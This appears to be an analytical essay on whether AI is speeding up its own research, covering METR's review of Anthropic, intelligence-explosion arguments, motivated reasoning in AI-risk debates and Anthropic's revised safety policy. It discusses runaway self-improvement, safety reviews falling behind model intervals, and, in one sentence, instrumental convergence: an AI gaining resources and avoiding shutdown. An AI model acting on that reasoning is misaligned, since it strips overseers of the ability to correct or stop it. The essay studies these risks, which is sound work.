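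Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring whether AI research feeds on itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none of them autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so a change in how leniently the models rate could look like a change in the research.

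The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would move only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from the work Claude shares with people. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a share can't exceed 100%, and the last tasks people hand over may be the hardest to automate.

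### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's autumn investigation measured the pace of progress more directly. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

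METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, as measured by the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate relies partly on three unreleased models. thezvi observes that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

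Anthropic's published estimates were somewhat lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because METR had data on newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

METR's confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also warns that the index mainly covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's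 progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic made about 1.9 years of progress in one year, and AI accounted for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which answers one of forecasters' doubts about Mythos in the spring. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted so long.

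This is partly an argument by elimination, and outsiders can't check whether METR ruled out enough alternatives, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's.

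Even if METR is right about the pace and its cause, it has not measured *r*. A company that goes from one steady pace to another twice as fast has had a single gain, and the next doubling could take as long as the last. To show a runaway loop, METR would need to find that the pace keeps rising without a matching rise in staff and computing power. It has some evidence that this could be happening. Uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* translates METR's summary, which reports signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

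### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

In the extreme case, called an *intelligence explosion*, AI improves itself so quickly that it soon far surpasses people at almost everything. Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which in the doubling model is roughly the strength needed to keep *r* at 1 without extra resources. He expects AI to do research autonomously one day, but he doubts that this would cause an explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

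His evidence comes largely from OpenAI's own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Autonomous research requires long chains of such tasks. At that rate, an AI would complete 20 tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, if success on each task were independent of the others. But agents can notice a mistake and try again, so this calculation is too pessimistic for work in which mistakes are easy to detect.

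The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They infer that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, the steady trend of recent years depended on growing budgets, and AI would have to replace that growth in spending before it could speed up progress.

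Noahpinion contrasts this with an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics. In about three years, AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem, and Patel says it has improved in this way wherever it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. He calculates that an automated researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never sleeps would do about 50 times as much work each week.

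Patel's comparison is weakest where research depends on experiments. A computer can check a proof quickly, but someone may have to train a large model to find out whether a training method works in one. If experiments take half of a project's time and can't run any faster, a researcher who works 50 times as fast finishes the project only about twice as fast. Patel could answer that better researchers need fewer experiments, or can learn more from small ones. Neither side has published data that would settle how far this is true.

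METR's report counts most against Naam's September claim that there was no sign yet of faster progress. It counts less against his estimate of the feedback loop's strength, because the pace of progress can double once even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Cunningham and his co-authors don't rule out either outcome. They list several reasons an acceleration might stall, including shortages of data and computing power, and AI becoming good at research without improving as much at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. The least certain quantity in their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and they describe their estimates as a very loose first draft.

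Not long ago, forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of progress, measured in effective computing power, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't prove them wrong, because it uses a different measure and is below three, but the forecasts run until 2029.

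Noahpinion doubts that the dispute matters much for policy. If AI progress reaches a point where it explodes, halving the pace might only move the date from 2028 to 2030, and steady progress would make AI superhuman at most things fairly soon anyway. That is a reasonable objection to relying on a slowdown alone, but two more years would give researchers more measurements for estimating *r*, which is currently their main difficulty.

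### Is it a dragon king?

Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that has its own amplifying mechanism. METR's findings suggest that AI has such a mechanism, because it appears to be speeding up AI research. The mechanism isn't fully active yet, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and seldom contributes on its own.

Calling self-improving AI a dragon king is currently a forecast, because the extreme event has not happened. Sornette identifies a dragon king by comparing it with a large population of ordinary events. AI has no such population, only a few notable models a year, and the jump to Mythos is the nearest thing to an outlier.

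Sornette's warning signs are difficult to apply for the same reason. In AI, they might be longer delays in containing incidents, different companies' models improving in step, and larger jumps between models. Nobody has published a long data series for any of these. METR's lower figure for all developers suggests that Anthropic was pulling away from the others rather than improving in step with them. A feedback loop inside a single company could still run away, however.

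### Signs that would come early enough

Anthropic's safety policy already has a trigger of this kind. The company must decide whether it is making, or expects to make, as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains two further conditions. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The second condition is in effect a test of whether *r* is below 1.

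In the earlier example, with *r* at 0.8, a year's progress reaches twice that of the first year after about 39 months, which leaves 21 months. When it reaches four times, only eight months are left. A twofold trigger is therefore early enough for a company that has its safeguards ready or a regulator that already has the power to act, but not for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. If officials wait a year to confirm the measurement, they have nine months left.

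Benchmark scores make this worse because they lag behind the research. By the time scores show a faster trend, a company has already developed the models being tested and begun work on the next ones. Anthropic also said in August that its most concrete tests of research tasks were beginning to saturate, so they no longer measured all of a new model's gains (Benzinga, 2026). That made the company less confident that it was still below the twofold line.

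Spending on AI agents rises earlier, because researchers have to use the agents before the agents can improve anything. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending can rise without any effect on progress, so a rise is a reason to look more closely but isn't enough to trigger a slowdown.

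The length of research tasks that AI completes without help would be a more specific sign, since people remain a bottleneck as long as they have to step in when it gets stuck. If that length began to grow quickly at high success rates, Naam's main evidence against an explosion would weaken. OpenAI has published such data, and other companies could do so at little risk, because success rates don't reveal how they train their models.

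Another sign is how long safety checks take compared with the interval between models. Rodriguez points out that each faster step leaves less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build the next. In the example, a three-month safety review fits easily into the first doubling, but by the eighth it takes longer than the doubling. A company could notice this without estimating *r*. However, the eighth doubling begins only after 47 months, so the company would have to watch the margin shrink before then.

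Nobody knows how often these signs would give false alarms and lead a company to slow down unnecessarily, because they have no track record. Anthropic's experience shows that a company can also miss the signs. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week earlier, it had described this only as a possibility.

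### Who can see the evidence

The companies hold almost all of this evidence. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

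METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold. METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then. The public could not have known in August how close the decision was.

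On 10 November Anthropic announced in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on expectations is sensible when measurements lag, but it makes the judgement harder to check. In the document, Anthropic didn't identify the models or say how much acceleration it expected. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic redacted those too.

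Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. If the loop is real, he is right that a public recipe for it would be harmful. But the public mainly needs a measurement of the methods' combined effect, rather than a list of the methods. Cunningham and his co-authors list data they would like companies to release.

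Some evidence may be impossible to publish without revealing the methods. In such cases, thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could read the full report of about 100 pages without giving it to the company's competitors.

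## What research says about beliefs that follow policy preferences

When companies keep much of the evidence private, everyone else can more easily believe what suits them. *Motivated reasoning* means reaching a belief because one wants it to be true or useful, rather than because the evidence supports it. In the standard account, a 1990 review called "The Case for Motivated Reasoning", the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they also want to feel objective. They need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so their wishes affect which memories they search and how much proof they demand.

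In one of Kunda's earlier experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, and there was no such difference among men. The women gave their sincere opinions, and probably few noticed that their coffee drinking had affected their judgment.

On this account, motivated reasoning is easiest when the evidence fits several answers. A person can't easily believe that AI has stopped improving. But a steady trend and a runaway feedback loop can produce the same early measurements, so a person who wants to believe in either can make a plausible case for it.

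### When people dislike the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people deny a problem because they dislike the usual remedy for it. Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read a proposal for a carbon tax or another kind of regulation, while others read one that relied on the free market, such as through new green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), 55% of Republicans who read the free-market proposal accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

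Liberals showed the same tendency on crime. When the proposed solution to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

Each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, and only some of them were Republicans. If 30 Republicans had read each version, the 33-point gap would have a margin of error of about 23 points. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

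In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) describe the reverse effect, *solution attraction*, in which people exaggerate a problem because they like the remedy. In four experiments, issues that had not divided liberals and conservatives began to divide them once the researchers paired the issues with an ideological solution. The experiments measured how important people thought a problem was, which is not quite the same as whether they believed it existed.

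Both effects could apply to AI. An accelerationist who opposes licensing has a motive to doubt that models are dangerous, and someone who has long wanted to restrict technology companies has a motive to believe that they are. Many people also first heard about the risk together with a proposed remedy, since the best-known warning of 2023 was a letter asking for a pause.

### Whether skill makes it worse

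In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults in 2013 and found that people who were good with numbers were more prone to letting their policy preferences shape their beliefs. Most AI researchers are good with numbers.

Each participant saw a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of the others, so patients did better without it. Many people wrongly conclude that the cream works because they notice the large number 223. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence of how a ban on concealed handguns affected crime. The researchers also swapped the column headings, so that the correct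 answer sometimes suited liberals and sometimes conservatives.

Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the gun ban. Skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so highly numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than less numerate ones did. Kahan and colleagues explain this as loyalty to a group, because one voter's mistake about gun crime has no effect on policy, while disagreeing with friends about it may end those friendships.

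Later studies have mostly failed to find that numerical skill makes the bias worse. Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure, but their study was testing a way to reduce bias, and a guest post on Kahan's website, Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), asked whether it was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) did not reproduce the effect either. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested five contentious issues with a nationally representative sample and found that more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the correct answer suited their politics.

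The simpler bias, in which people read a table more accurately when it favours their side, has held up better. Stagnaro and colleagues still found it after allowing for what people already believed. But the bias doesn't always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports that Democrats and Republicans did equally well on tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines, even though these subjects were politically contested.

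None of these participants made AI policy for a living. Unlike the voter in Kahan's example, an executive or official can suffer serious consequences from a wrong forecast, but also has colleagues and funders who reward opinions they agree with.

### Disagreement without a motive

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out in "Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning" (2020) that prior beliefs can explain differences that researchers often attribute to motive. When researchers compare how two political groups judge the same evidence, the groups already hold different beliefs, which can reasonably lead them to different judgments even if they only want the truth.

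Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that AI research is speeding up, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. An unfamiliar institute reports that it is. Both start with a 50% chance that the institute is reliable, meaning always right, and assume that otherwise its reports are coin tosses. If *q* is a person's prior belief that research is speeding up, the rules of probability give

*P*(reliable | report) = 2*q* / (2*q* + 1)

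Ana now puts the probability that the institute is reliable at 62%, while Ben puts it at 29%. Each could accuse the other of accepting or dismissing evidence to suit a policy, but both followed the same rule and neither had a motive to do that. A sceptic who distrusts METR's report on Anthropic and a worried reader who trusts it may be in the same position as Ana and Ben.

The objection also applies to Kahan's experiment, because someone already confident that gun bans work has good reason to recheck a table that suggests otherwise. It is less of a problem for Campbell and Kay, who varied the remedy among people of the same party. If the versions were assigned at random, both groups of Republicans should have started with similar beliefs.

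Even so, those Republicans may have judged the source by the remedy. A reader who sees a climate forecast next to a carbon tax may conclude that activists wrote both, and trust the forecast less. That judgement about credibility might be fair or unfair, but it is different from disbelieving the forecast because one doesn't want it to be true.

### Manufactured doubt

Documents sometimes reveal people's motives. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies, and later opponents of rules on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, exploited the fact that science is never completely certain. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The tobacco companies paid for research into other causes of disease and kept asking for more proof, while their own scientists privately accepted much of what the companies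 disputed in public.

Money was only part of the explanation. A few prominent physicists took part in several of these disputes, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the physicists were Cold War anti-communists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. If so, their fear of regulation led them to attack the evidence, which is something like solution aversion.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI executives, unlike tobacco companies, have publicly warned that their technology could cause human extinction. In May 2023 Altman and Amodei signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

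*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes one critic, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, who called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. On this view, companies talk about distant catastrophe to look responsible and to distract from the harm their products already do.

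The theory that self-interest shapes what companies say about AI risk can't be tested if denying a danger and announcing it both count as evidence of self-interest. A testable version has to predict which dangers companies will stress. For example, it might predict that they will stress speculative dangers and play down harms for which courts could already make them pay. The theory doesn't easily explain why Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block his own company's releases. Sætra and Danaher sensibly recommend judging the size of a risk separately from the politics of raising it, since a company could warn of extinction for selfish reasons and still be right.

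The most damning evidence against the tobacco companies was the difference between their private documents and their public statements. There is little similar evidence in AI so far. The private version of Anthropic's August risk report was less definite than the public one, but only about a judgment that could have gone either way.

### Worried and sceptical forecasters

For "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants were split between specialists worried about AI and sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. They looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

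The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Even settling one of the best cruxes that could be resolved by 2030 was expected to close the 20-point gap by only about one point.

Arithmetic explains some of this stubbornness. As odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 0.12% is about 1 to 830. If both groups accept new evidence that makes the odds ten times higher, the worried group's estimate rises to 71% and the sceptics' to 1.2%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though both groups responded identically to the evidence.

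The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. The institute attributed much of the dispute to differences in long-run expectations and basic worldview, and little of it to misunderstanding between the groups.

A suspicious reader could reply that a danger over a thousand years is easy to admit because it calls for no policy today. The study can't rule that out, since it looked for cruxes about risk and did not test whether participants' policy preferences influenced their forecasts.

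People's beliefs about AI risk may also depend on which arguments they have encountered. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Some of them might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people also tend to read about what already worries them.

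Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2024 in which forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts for an even chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years, although no one's policy depends on which wording is used. Forecasts held this loosely would be easy to shift to suit a policy preference, but they also vary widely for other reasons.

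### Narratives and industry money

Studies of AI camps' narratives find that the way a camp describes AI corresponds to the policy it favours. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts by MIRI, Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalised communities. MIRI forecasts extinction and calls for global controls, Andreessen describes self-reinforcing growth and argues for freedom from regulation, and DAIR describes present injustice and argues for a right to refuse harmful technology.

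Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto-style text for each camp. A manifesto is meant to combine a diagnosis with a demand, so both are to be expected, and readers can't tell from the text which the writer held first. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a comparison of Chinese, American, French and German policy documents. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but set out different paths, so the same description can evidently support more than one policy.

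Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and found many bold claims with little support. That is a useful criticism of those papers, but Bareis and colleagues did not examine comparable papers arguing for faster development, so they can't show that worried writers are worse in this respect than others. They also have a policy preference, since they think speculation about catastrophe gets in the way of regulating present harms. They credit Andreessen, who opposes any slowdown, with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking.

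Research on industry influence has mostly measured companies' opportunities to affect what experts think. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and ten mentioned influence over academics. Neither study shows how often companies succeed in changing experts' views.

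In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94% of the reviews by writers with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. A similar study could compare the conclusions of papers on AI risk by funding source, including both philanthropists who fear AI and companies that sell it. But even a gap that large wouldn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because funders may choose people who already agree with them.

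### Four explanations

Framing and policy could go together for at least four reasons.

*Belief drives policy.* People judge the risk and then choose a policy to suit it. Yudkowsky turned against building superintelligence after he changed his mind about the danger, which fits this order.

*Policy drives belief.* People want a policy and come to believe whatever supports it, as in solution aversion and solution attraction.

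A shared worldview can shape both a person's beliefs about risk and their policy preferences. Someone who distrusts central planning may doubt experts' long-range forecasts and also dislike licensing agencies, without either opinion causing the other. It can be hard to tell a shared worldview from motivated reasoning, as with the physicists in *Merchants of Doubt*.

*People choose employers who agree with them.* Suppose half of all AI researchers fear a runaway feedback loop, and they are four times as likely as the others to join a company that talks about it. Then 80% of the researchers who join will have that fear, even though nobody has changed their mind.

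| Explanation | What one would expect | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Belief drives policy | People who change their forecast change their policy afterwards | Repeated surveys of the same people, before and after a surprise such as the Hugging Face attack |
| Policy drives belief | The same warning seems less likely when it comes with an unwelcome remedy | An experiment that attaches remedies to warnings at random |
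| Shared worldview | Among people with similar general attitudes, framing and policy are only weakly linked | Attitudes to government and technology from before people had views on AI |
| Choice of employer | Recruits already agree with the employer and change little after joining | Views recorded before hiring, during employment and after leaving |

Several of these can be true of the same person. A researcher might join a company because she shares its outlook, then grow more certain because everyone around her agrees. Even if employees' views move towards their employer's, that wouldn't prove a motive, because they may have seen evidence that outsiders can't. Comparing them with outside evaluators who had the same access would help, since the evaluators would know much of what the staff know without depending on the company in the same way.

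The employees' open letter of July 2026 is a small piece of evidence on this point. The signatories asked for pacing before Amodei did, so they were not simply repeating their chief executives. They could still have chosen their employers partly for the companies' views on safety.

An experiment that assigns remedies at random would be the most direct test of whether policy drives belief. Researchers would show AI professionals the same forecast, followed by either a licensing scheme or faster permits for data centres, and ask how likely the forecast is. About 40 people in each group would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as Campbell and Kay's. A ten-point effect is more plausible among specialists, and researchers would need about 400 people in each group to detect it. They would also have to run the test separately for accelerationists and for advocates of a pause.

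## Tests for telling an honest framing from a motivated one

Until someone runs such an experiment, readers can judge a particular speaker only by what that person has said and done in public. Seven tests can help. An honest speaker should do better on them than someone whose description of AI serves a policy or interest they already had, though none of the tests reveals a motive.

### One standard for harms and benefits

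Someone who follows the evidence should ask for about as much of it to believe in a benefit as to believe in a harm. Someone who already wants a policy has a reason to ask for less evidence for claims that support it.

One test of a framing is to restate a loss as a missed gain. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the researchers said that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% of participants chose it. When they described the same result as 400 people dying, only 22% did.

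Kratsios, the White House science adviser, does badly on this test, because he called AI's risks speculative but didn't say the same of the prosperity he expects from it. Andreessen counts the deaths that slower AI would fail to prevent but doesn't estimate how many faster AI might cause. Pause advocates can make the opposite mistake. The 2025 statement against superintelligence requires a broad scientific consensus on safety, but no evidence about what people would lose under a prohibition. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone is no reason to resist a change, because the results might also be better than expected.

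This test can mislead if people confuse the standard of evidence they apply to a forecast with the weight they give to its outcome. Someone may reasonably act on a lower probability of extinction than they would require for a delayed medicine, because extinction is permanent. They fail the test only if they call one forecast speculative and accept an equally uncertain one without question.

### The same claim to every audience

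The facts about AI don't depend on who is listening. In February 2023 OpenAI promised to act as if the risks were existential, but three months later Altman was much vaguer about the danger when he spoke to senators. New evidence is unlikely to explain so quick a change.

An example with invented figures shows how much such a change should count. Suppose honest speakers change their framing between audiences 20% of the time and motivated speakers do so 60% of the time. A reader starts with even odds that a speaker is motivated and then sees a change:

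*P*(motivated | change) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The reader should now be 75% confident that the speaker is motivated. If the speaker had not changed, that confidence would have fallen to 33%. A reader who began at only 10% would reach 25% after seeing a change, so most speakers who changed would still be honest.

A change of framing is evidence of motive only if motivated speakers change their framing more often than honest ones do, and nobody has measured either rate for AI. Honest people adapt to the questions they get, and Altman was answering a senator who had brought up jobs. A company with a good communications department may repeat one message everywhere. If motivated speakers changed their framing less often, a change would be a sign of honesty.

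### A stated object of prediction

One test is whether a claim is specific enough to be proved wrong. A vague claim fits almost any outcome, which is convenient for someone who will want the same policy whatever happens. Governments vary a lot in how specific they are. California's SB 53 sets the number of deaths or amount of damage that makes an incident catastrophic. The British prime minister's office said that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", which could refer to test scores, useful work or the pace of research, and forecasters have predicted some of these better than others.

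People can choose a precisely defined thing to predict because it gives the answer they want. A developer who talks only about average model error will sound like a careful forecaster without saying anything about harm.

A precisely defined risk can also be impossible to measure. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its thresholds for dangerous capabilities proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Someone who speaks vaguely about biological risk may therefore be describing the evidence accurately.

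### Conditions for changing one's mind

People who say in advance what would change their minds will find it harder to explain away evidence against their views. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That is a good condition because it has a date and could easily count against him.

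The reported condition is still loose enough to argue about because it doesn't specify how often an assistant can fail and still count as one that "works." His later exception for a "discontinuity" has no date or definition.

The test can mislead when a speaker names a condition that will never be met, or when an honest speaker names one that turns out to be a mistake. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future well enough to choose the right commitment, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly. A person who abandons a badly chosen condition and explains why may therefore be more honest than one who satisfies only its wording.

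### Forecasts that can be scored

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Over many questions, forecasters who exaggerate to support a policy will accumulate large penalties.

Yudkowsky and Soares do badly on this test. They don't say when a superintelligence will arrive, and if they are right that it will kill everyone, nobody will be left to check their prediction. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, does somewhat better. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from the project, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. That forecast could turn out to be wrong, but it might take a decade to find out.

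Scoring works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. After a quiet year their penalties are 0.0025 and 0.000001. Their forecasts differ fiftyfold, but both penalties are so close to zero that a decade of quiet years would barely separate the two forecasters. The test therefore favours people who make many short-term forecasts, who aren't necessarily more honest about catastrophe.

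### Accepting a cost

Listeners have little reason to believe a speaker when they know the speaker has a motive to mislead them. Political scientists study this problem under the name of costly signalling. The paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes how bad outcomes, including war, can follow when nobody can send a credible signal. One remedy is to do something that an insincere person would lose too much by doing.

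Suppose a company can pause its training at a cost *c*. It gains *b* in reputation and better products, whether or not it cares about safety. A sincere company also values the added safety at *s*. An insincere company will pause if *c* is less than *b*, and a sincere one will pause if *c* is less than *b* + *s*. A pause therefore tells them apart only when

*b* < *c* < *b* + *s*

Suppose *b* is $150 million and *s* is $100 million. Both companies would accept a pause that cost $100 million, so accepting it wouldn't show which one is sincere. Only the sincere company would accept a cost of $200 million. Neither would accept $300 million, so refusing a very expensive pause doesn't prove that a company is insincere.

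Three episodes in 2026 show how hard it is to apply this to real companies.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy built on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way, the company had to have stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company called the policy "a public commitment" not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

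The pledge was weaker than it sounded, because the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In May 2025 a critic had already published a forum post called *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

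Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger ones, such as protection against theft by state-backed hackers, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to adopt stronger measures if its rivals did or if it had a clear lead. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it said were not hard commitments.

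Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the thresholds were ambiguous, politicians had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted the company's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hadn't crossed it, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

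The commercial reading is that Anthropic dropped the promise to avoid delaying its newest products. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, which would have required a pause. A company that had never meant to keep the promise would also have dropped it before it came due. Karnofsky replies that he had wanted the change for about a year, and that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

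Anthropic's later announcement that it had met its threshold for faster AI research supports both readings. That threshold closely resembles the higher of the two research thresholds in the old policy. By Karnofsky's account, crossing the old one would have required a pause or slowdown unless Anthropic invoked the exception. The new policy had removed that requirement, so the February change probably benefited the company greatly. But Karnofsky had also predicted that honest reporting would be easier without such severe consequences, and Anthropic did report that it had met the threshold.

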